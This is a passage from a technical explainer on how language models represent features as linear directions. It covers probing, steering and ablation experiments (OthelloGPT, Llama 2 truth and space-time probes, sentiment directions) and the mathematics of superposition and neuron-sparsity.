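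Zhang and McCoy fitted such representations to real networks. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences, they replaced the true hidden vector with the fitted one, and the network still produced the right output 99.97 percent of the time. In three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the fit explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the activation vector at the full stop of a sentence. Much of the variance remained unexplained, and the test was easy because every sentence had the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*" and the researchers supplied the roles themselves.

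## Evidence from probes and interventions that directions carry features

Researchers have tested the hypothesis one feature at a time. Their evidence ranges from probes that read a feature accurately to edits that remove a behaviour. The table lists four kinds of result, from weakest to strongest.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe reads the feature from new examples of the same kind | That the layer lacks the information, or holds it only in a non-linear form | The model may never use the information, or the probe may read something correlated with it |
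| The same probe works on new kinds of data | That the probe depends on a quirk of its training examples | Something else may go along with the feature in all the data sets |
| Adding the direction changes behaviour as predicted | That later layers ignore the direction | The model may normally rely on something else |
| Ablating the direction removes the behaviour | That the model can do without the direction | The direction may carry other features too |

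### What a linear probe can read

In the two-player board game Othello, each move captures some of the opponent's pieces and turns them over to the player's own colour. OthelloGPT, a small transformer with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could read the board from OthelloGPT's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

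A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the much better linear results mentioned earlier by labelling each piece "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. On 1,000 games that the probes had not seen, the accuracies were:

| Probe | Range across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2–75.0% |
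| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9–99.6% |
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 33.9–37.0% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in a game scored 61.8 percent. Even a score of 75 percent is less impressive than it seems, because nearly half the squares are empty on average over a game, and a probe that found the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73 percent.

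A little algebra shows how one labelling can be linear and the other not. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. A piece is black exactly when $m t = +1$. A linear probe that has access to $m$ and $t$ computes

$$s(m,t) = a\,m + b\,t + c$$

For a linear probe to identify black pieces, $s(1,1)$ and $s(-1,-1)$ must be positive, while $s(1,-1)$ and $s(-1,1)$ must be negative. But each pair sums to $2c$, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ works. A non-linear probe can identify black pieces by multiplying $m$ by $t$.

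*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the "mine or yours" test and got almost the same accuracies, from 90.8 to 99.5 percent. Its linear probe worked even on a single-layer OthelloGPT. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher probed for the wrong feature.

The network with random weights is a control for the probe itself. A probe with millions of training examples might learn to compute the board from any scrambled record of the moves. Since it can't do so from a random network, the trained network must have done most of the computation.

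Othello squares have three possible states, but many features are continuous. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 the names of places, historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They then fitted a non-linear probe with 256 neurons to the same activations. The numbers below are $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains on names it has not seen:

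| Data | 7B, linear | 7B, non-linear | 70B, linear | 70B, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

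The non-linear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02 and sometimes did worse, so the linear probe could extract nearly all the information that either could. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It fell noticeably when ten random tokens came before the name, but asking the model for the location or date made little difference.

The main objection to all such results is that a probe can find information the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection and a related one. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country but no representation of latitude. A linear probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, and the sum would place every city at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training labels, not from the model.

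### Testing the probe on new kinds of data

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on every country but one and tested them on the missing country. For each place, they measured error as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the error for world places from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised the error only from 0.105 to 0.122, but leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433.

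The probe usually placed a country left out of its training data in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. This counts against the idea that the model just has a separate activation direction for each country, because the probe would have learned no useful weight for the missing country's direction. The model could still have a list of larger or overlapping regions, and Gurnee and Tegmark call their evidence weak.

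Newer work on the same data suggests that a single direction is too simple a description of how the model represents time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) examines Llama 2 7B using 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020. It fits several smooth functions of the release date that a linear map can read from the activations. Together, these functions trace a curve. A linear probe for the year can still succeed on such a curve, much as one axis of the number spiral gives a number's size.

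Testing on new kinds of data matters even more for truth probes, because true sentences differ from false ones in many other ways. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a likely sentence and names two things that often occur together. Earlier truth probes had also failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore built separate sets of simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions of some of them.

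When a statement is negated, the more probable wording is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.95 for statements about Spanish translations and −0.89 for their negations. They also trained probes on text that made no factual claim but ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the translation statements without negation, but worse than chance on data where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

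Probes trained on number comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", transferred much better. In the 13B and 70B models, they classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 percent accuracy. Statements about numbers and statements about translations have little in common except that each is true or false, so this is fairly strong evidence for a general truth feature.

The result depends on model size, though. In the 13B model, true and false statements about "larger than" separated in the opposite direction to those about "smaller than", but in the 70B model both separated in the same direction. Because all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, the tests can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

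### Adding a direction

A successful intervention gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds. Nanda and colleagues added their probe directions to OthelloGPT's residual stream at every layer, to turn an opponent's piece into one of the player's own or to remove it. In each of 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing moves.

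| Errors per position | No edit | Non-linear edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a piece's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a piece | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The non-linear edit needed several steps of gradient descent for each position, and simple addition did at least as well. So the model uses the board state that the probes decode, but it may also have other ways of finding moves. Late in the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer, before the whole board became readable.

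Gurnee and Tegmark tested a single neuron in Llama 2 7B. Its activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works of entertainment. They fixed the neuron at different values while the model completed prompts ending "was written in 19", which changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in the layer.

The experiments on truth show that two equally accurate probes can be very different as edits. Marks and Tegmark showed the model statements about Spanish words, each followed by a label, "TRUE" or "FALSE", and asked it to label a new one. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement. Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Their score for turning false statements into true ones is

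$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ is $-0.6$ for false statements and $0.6$ for true ones, an edit that raises the false statements to $0.3$ scores $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with its usual confidence. For Llama 2 13B, the scores were:

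| Training statements | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false | Difference in means, false to true | Difference in means, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Their directions differ because logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, has to avoid being misled by other features. Suppose that truth has the direction $(1,0)$ and that an unrelated feature, which varies from sentence to sentence, lies along $(1,1)$. An activation vector is then

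$$x = t\,(1,0) + f\,(1,1)$$

The best vector for reading truth is $(1,-1)$, because $(1,-1)\cdot x = t$ for any value of $f$. Adding $(0.5,-0.5)$ raises this reading by 1, but it also removes half a unit of the other feature, because $(0.5,-0.5) = (1,0) - 0.5\,(1,1)$. The difference in means recovers $(1,0)$, and adding that vector changes only truth. An inverse covariance matrix converts between the difference in means and the reading vector, as with Park and colleagues' word vectors, but here the covariance is that of the activations. In the 70B model, logistic regression did much better. After training on statements about cities, it scored 0.99 for turning true statements about Spanish words into false ones.

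The last row of the table shows why a direction's effects may not reveal what it represents. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly, yet it moved false statements 70 percent of the way to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are so closely correlated for these translations. As with probes, researchers need test statements on which truth and probability disagree to show that the edit changes truth.

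All of these directions came from labelled examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that it is active for text about the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and adds in the announcement *Golden Gate Claude* that it also responds to pictures of the bridge. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

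This was evidence that the method could work in a large commercial model, and that a direction found without labels could have a recognisable effect. But the feature's name may overstate how closely it tracks the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only strong activations. A comment on the post explains that weak activations could still matter, because if another part of the model combines a weak bridge signal with something else, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" won't explain the result. Turning a feature up to a high value tests only the range where the label already fits.

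### Removing a direction

Adding a large vector can also push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Tigges and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping values between texts. They took a positive and a negative review and replaced the positive review's projection onto the sentiment direction with the negative review's. They left everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged.

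The paper compares several methods for finding the direction in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a small set of made-up film reviews. The table shows, for each method's best layer, how often the swap reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative word.

| Direction | Made-up reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the effect of the swap | 100% | 53.5% |
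| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The random-direction control shows that replacing one component of an activation vector does almost nothing by itself. The success rate is much lower on real reviews than on made-up ones, so the direction carries only part of what the model uses to judge ordinary text. Swapping two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the success rate on real reviews to 49 and 39 percent, respectively, perhaps because the larger subspaces fitted the made-up reviews too closely.

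The 76 percent loss of above-chance accuracy mentioned earlier came from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, on real reviews that it had classified correctly before ablation. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced its accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, where chance is 50. Ablating random directions changed it by less than 1 percent. Accuracy stayed 12 points above chance without the sentiment direction, so the model doesn't depend on that direction alone.

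Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points, nearly half of the total drop. Commas have no sentiment themselves, but the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase at them. Testing only words like "terrible" would have missed this effect.

The sentiment directions were not sparse. Tigges and colleagues expected this, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Lee and colleagues list similar reports of linear directions for sycophancy, hallucination and refusal in models such as Qwen 2.5 7B.

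### Frequency in the training data

Only some relations between facts have a simple linear form. Earlier researchers could use this form to match over 80 percent of countries to their largest cities, but under 30 percent of stars to their constellations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how closely this difference follows frequency in the training data.

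They looked for a linear map, which is a broader idea than a single direction. Let $s$ be the activation vector for a subject such as "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ the final activation vector from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The model computes $o$ from $s$ through many non-linear steps. The approximation is

$$o \approx W s + b$$

where $W$ is the average, over eight examples, of the matrix that describes how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would predict another example's object, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

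They then searched about 2 trillion tokens to count how often about 10,000 subjects and objects appeared together in the same training sequence, and tested the OLMo models at eight points during training. How often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together correlated with the causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone.

The average causality score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training. The numbers are consistent with larger models needing fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish it.

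Frequency also helps a model learn the facts, so the two effects are hard to separate. By the end of training, the causality score and the model's accuracy differed by only 11 percent on average. Stars and constellations were an exception. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time after seeing a few examples, but the causality score was only 44 percent. The pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average. The model can therefore recall facts that this linear map doesn't capture, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

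The quality of the linear maps also helps predict how often objects occurred in a model's training data. A predictor fitted on OLMo used it to estimate these counts for GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a predictor based on the model's output probabilities. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

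The frequency of individual pairs can't fully explain a feature such as truth, which applies to statements about anything. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different cause. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so working out whether the text so far is reliable helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to linearly separate true statements from false ones. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this pattern. Truth directions may also arise in other ways.

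### How reliably one vector steers

Most of the intervention results so far are averages over many inputs, which can hide a lot of variation between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looks at individual inputs instead. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One set tests for short-sightedness by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week.

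Braun gave the model each of 250 questions twice, once followed by the short-sighted answer and once by the other answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activation vectors at layer 13. Braun added it while the model answered 500 new questions and measured whether the short-sighted answer's score rose relative to the other answer's.

The intervention had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 percent in some sets to 50 percent in others. Too little training data is unlikely to be the reason, because in most sets a vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500.

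Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is how well the individual differences agree with their average. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference for question $i$ and $z$ is the steering vector, the agreement is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot z}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

If two questions have differences $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, both of length 1, the steering vector is their average, $(0.2,0.4)$, which has a length of only about 0.45. Its cosine with each difference is also about 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees.

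The other measurement is how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector. Project the activations for both kinds of answer onto it, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the two averages and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ the variances. The separation is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

A value of 2 means that the averages are two standard deviations apart. Across the 36 sets, higher agreement and higher separation both correlated with larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

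Changing the training prompts didn't make steering reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. Different kinds of prompt could produce vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in very different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07 in Braun's thesis. Yet behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were generally hard to steer with the others.

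Adding instructions to the prompts made the individual differences agree much more closely, but it didn't make steering more reliable. The differences may agree simply because the prompts share an instruction. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but raising it doesn't produce a better vector.

When Braun also projected the activations onto directions found by two standard linear classifiers, even the hard behaviours separated almost completely. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers were trained on only 1,000 activation vectors of 4,096 dimensions, and Braun measured separation on those same vectors. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels. Separation on new questions would be stronger evidence.

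Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The results show that many of these behaviours lack a single direction that works for every question, but not that their representation is non-linear. A set of questions about "personality" may mix several features, each with its own direction, and the average of those directions would then fit none of the features well. The experiments also cover only one model from 2023, at one layer, answering multiple-choice questions.

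### Directions that overlap

Experiments on newer models show that steering can work but also change other features. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions in two Llama 3 models from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. They projected 360 words onto these directions and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlation with the ratings for the matching scale was above 0.3 for every direction and above 0.8 for some. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

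Directions for scales that people associate with each other also tended to point the same way. If all 32 directions had been orthogonal, three dimensions could have explained at most 9.4 percent of their variation. The best three explained more than 45 percent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and more than 33 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then prompted the models to choose whether a word was more associated with, say, "soft" or "hard", while steering along a different scale. They added the vector only at the word's tokens, so the edit could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the word, not by directly making "soft" a more likely next token. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. In general, the closer two directions were, the larger the side effect. Both the side effects and the intended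 effects were much smaller in the 70B model.

These side effects are interference by the definition of a clean edit, but they may also be accurate, because people who find a thing beautiful tend to rate it as softer. Editing with a "beautiful" vector that has its component along "soft" removed would leave the softness reading unchanged, but the vector would not match what people mean by "beautiful" quite as well.

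## What makes a feature vector sparse, and why models spread features over neurons

Unlike the overlap between two directions, such as "beautiful" and "soft", neuron-sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, because it describes how a vector's length is spread over particular axes.

### Measuring neuron-sparsity

The simplest measure is the number of nonzero entries. It treats an entry of 0.001 the same as an entry of 1, so a vector that comes out of training, which rarely contains exact zeros, usually counts as fully dense. Other measures use the squared entries, which add up to the squared length. One is the share of the squared length in the largest entry or the largest ten. Another is the participation ratio, which estimates how many neurons effectively make up a vector $z$:

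$$\mathrm{PR}(z) = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^4}$$

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme entries dominate. For a vector over $n$ neurons whose entries average about zero, it is

$$\mathrm{kurt}(z) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^2\right)^2} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{PR}(z)}$$

The standard formula first subtracts the mean from every entry, which leaves the kurtosis undefined when all entries are identical, so the table below uses the simpler version. The table compares three vectors of length 1 in a layer of 100 neurons: $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, $(0.1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$ and a typical random direction.

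| Measure | One neuron | Evenly spread | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero entries | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Share in the top neuron | 100% | 1% | about 8% |
| Share in the top ten neurons | 100% | 10% | about 43% |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 100 | about 34 |
| Kurtosis | 100 | 1 | about 3 |

A random direction already has almost half its squared length in ten neurons, so a large share is informative only when compared with the share expected by chance. The measures can also disagree. The French direction from the four-neuron example, $(0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, has no zeros, but 64 percent of its squared length is in the first neuron and its participation ratio is only 2.2.

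Rotating the space changes all of these measures but leaves every dot product the same, since $(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u\cdot v$ for any rotation $R$. A suitable rotation turns the one-neuron vector into the evenly spread one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, illustrates this with two features along the axes of two neurons, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A 45-degree rotation turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features are still orthogonal and no information is lost.

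Neuron-sparsity is meaningful only relative to a privileged basis, such as the neurons of an MLP. Training also produces favoured residual coordinates, which we can detect by measuring kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues found that the average kurtosis of residual activation vectors was far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

### Why rare features can share dimensions

If every feature had its own neuron, each feature vector would be as sparse as possible, but a layer of 100 neurons could hold only 100 features. Superposition avoids this limit by letting features overlap.

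Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The layer stores a single number,

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

and two ReLUs read the features back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is present, $h = 1$ and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, $h = -1$ and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are present they cancel, and the layer can't distinguish this from the case where both are absent.

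With $p = 0.01$, both features are present in about one of every 10,000 inputs, and both readings are then wrong. The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and always report the other as absent, which is wrong in about one of every 100 inputs. The expected number of errors per input is $2p^2$ for sharing and $p$ for dropping a feature, so sharing produces fewer errors whenever $p$ is below one half, and far fewer when the features are very rare.

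The ReLU is essential here. A linear readout of $f_1$ explains at most half of its variance, however rare the features are, because $h$ contains as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training finds such arrangements. Their small network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

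$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the vector for feature $i$. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on more important features.

When the features were common, the network stored each of the most important ones in its own dimension and left out the rest. A network without the final ReLU did this no matter how rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example.

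The vectors for five equally important features, each present 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When only one feature is present, with a value of 1, the readings for the other four should be zero. Instead, its two neighbours have readings of $\cos 72° = 0.31$, and the other two have readings of $\cos 144° = -0.81$. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias reduces the positive ones. The bias also lowers the correct reading, which the network offsets by making the vectors longer. If several features are present at once, the errors add up, and the ReLU and bias are less effective at removing them.

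How much space a feature gets depends on how often it is present. When the researchers made one of the five features more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the others in two opposite pairs. The networks also tended to give orthogonal directions to features that occur together and opposite directions to features that never do.

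### From overlapping directions to shared neurons

Superposition concerns the angles between feature vectors and doesn't by itself determine how each vector is spread over neurons. In the network above, rotating $W$ leaves $W^\top W$, and therefore every output, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes the neurons a privileged basis. In this version, many neurons represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and the same network could contain both kinds.

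This version is a weak model of an MLP, because reconstructing the input doesn't require a hidden nonlinearity. If the hidden layer had a bias, training shifted the neurons into the range where the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The solutions were the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, on networks with only 10 features and 5 neurons.

In a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which Shi and colleagues describe, a network with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, a task that requires a nonlinearity. Trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them, with somewhat weakened outputs. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation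 pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Features in superposition can therefore still be neuron-sparse.

A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. The survey describes this in networks with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have had its own neuron. Random initial weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and regularisation during training kept those features on that neuron.

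### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a layer stores features linearly, meaning that its activation vector is a sum of feature vectors $a_j$, each multiplied by its feature's value $f_j$. The other is that a linear probe $b_i$ can read each value back. The reading is

$$b_i\cdot x = f_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

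The second term is the interference. Suppose $b_i\cdot a_i = 1$ for every feature, all the other products are at most $\varepsilon/k$ in size, and at most $k$ features are present, with values between $-1$ and $1$. The interference then adds up to at most $\varepsilon$. Random vectors with entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ are close enough to orthogonal for this when the number of dimensions $n$ is sufficiently large.

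For $N$ possible features, a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any combination of up to $k$ features, the required number of dimensions grows as follows:

| How the features are read | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By one fixed linear map | $k^2 \log N$ | $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\dfrac{N}{k}$ |
| By a search for the best sparse explanation | $k\log\dfrac{N}{k}$ | |

The number of possible features matters much less than the number present at once, $k$. With a linear map, going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles the sufficient number of dimensions, whereas doubling $k$ quadruples it. The search needs far fewer dimensions, but a single layer of a network can't perform it. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe doesn't help much, because if a neuron is active exactly when a feature is present, the linear reading inside it must already separate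 the two cases.

These bounds are worst-case because the linear map must work for every combination of $k$ features. Shi and colleagues point out that average accuracy can behave differently. A model of real text could let two features overlap heavily if they almost never occur together.

Computing new features takes a wider network than storing the same number of them. The survey cites a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute whether given pairs of yes-or-no features are both present. With depth and weight precision fixed, a network of width $n$ can handle at most about $n^2/\log n$ pairs if it must be possible to set it up for any list of that many pairs. The same width can store exponentially many features. One particular list may need a narrower network, since the limit is for networks that can be set up for any list.

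The storage bounds depend only on dot products, so they don't favour either sparse or dense vectors. The random vectors with entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$ have a participation ratio of $n$, the maximum, but rotated copies would work equally well. Fairly sparse vectors can also hold more features than there are neurons. Suppose each feature uses 5 of 100 neurons equally and no two features share more than one neuron. Up to 480 features fit, and no two have a cosine above 0.2.

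### How SAE features lie over neurons

An SAE trained on MLP activations gives each feature a vector over the neurons. In one such SAE, for a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons, about 92 percent of the feature vectors had less than 35 percent of their squared length in their top ten neurons. About 4 percent had more than 35 percent in a single neuron and little in the next nine, and the remaining 4 percent fell in between. These figures leave out features active on fewer than one token in 10,000.

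Most of the features are dense by this standard, but it is a strict one. A random direction in a layer of this size would have only about 5 percent of its squared length in its top ten neurons. Nearly all the features had higher kurtosis than random directions, so they were spread across many neurons but weighted some more heavily than others.

Results were similar in an SAE with 32,768 features for a two-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One neuron was the largest component of 475 features, including features for "once upon a time", excitement and verbs ending in "-ing". Most of the features examined had less than half of their squared length in their top ten neurons. The only features concentrated in one or a few neurons were common ones, active on more than one token in 1,000. This fits the toy models, in which more common features get more space to themselves.

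Two things could make SAE features look denser than the features the model uses. Training may add noise to a direction as many small entries. The SAE also reconstructs differences in neuron activity that don't affect the MLP's output. In the one-layer model, the MLP maps 2,048 neurons to only 512 outputs, so at least 1,536 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output.

### Bending the activation function

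It isn't obvious how an MLP computes with dense features. A linear step can't make new information readable by a linear probe, so the MLP's contribution has to come from its nonlinearity. But a feature spread over many neurons changes each of them only slightly, and a smooth activation function is almost straight over a small range. Cunningham once concluded that such features can't be where the important computation happens, and explains why this was wrong in the LessWrong post *Some additional SAE thoughts*.

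The argument uses GELU, a smooth activation function similar to Swish. Take a feature vector of length 1 over $n$ neurons, give it strength $x$, apply GELU to every neuron and project the result back onto the same vector. For a feature on one neuron, the output is $\mathrm{GELU}(x)$. If the feature is spread evenly, each neuron receives $x/\sqrt{n}$, and the output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\mathrm{GELU}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt n}\right) = \sqrt n\;\mathrm{GELU}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

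For 100 neurons this gives:

| Feature | Strength | Output at positive strength | Output at negative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | ±1 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| Spread over 100 neurons | ±1 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Spread over 100 neurons | ±10 | 8.41 | −1.59 |

At a strength of 1, the spread feature passes through at half its size but otherwise almost unchanged. At a strength of 10, the response has exactly the same shape as for one neuron, but is ten times as large. A feature spread over $n$ neurons must therefore be $\sqrt n$ times as strong as a one-neuron feature to produce the same nonlinear response. In the original worry, Cunningham implicitly assumed a factor of $n$, which would have been 100 here.

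The factor of $\sqrt n$ arises because GELU bends over a fixed range of inputs. A ReLU with no bias bends at zero, so a spread feature with only positive entries would engage its nonlinearity at any strength if nothing else were present. With a bias of $-1$, each neuron responds only to inputs above 1, and the factor of $\sqrt n$ returns. The gated neurons of Llama and Gemma multiply two readings of the input, so the rule doesn't apply to them directly. A feature that enters both readings weakly produces a very small response rather than a nearly linear one.

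The calculation also assumes that all the entries have the same sign. If half the entries are $0.1$ and half are $-0.1$, the output is

$$y = 5\,\big[\mathrm{GELU}(0.1x) - \mathrm{GELU}(-0.1x)\big] = 0.5\,x$$

This is a straight line at every strength, because $\mathrm{GELU}(u) - \mathrm{GELU}(-u) = u$. Most directions in a high-dimensional space have roughly balanced signs, so Cunningham infers that an MLP can use far fewer directions than there are nearly orthogonal ones. The random vectors from the storage bounds also have roughly balanced signs. However, the cancellation depends on reading the output along the same vector as the input. A reading vector with only positive entries would give a curve close to the absolute value of $x$, so features with mixed signs can still be used in non-linear computation.

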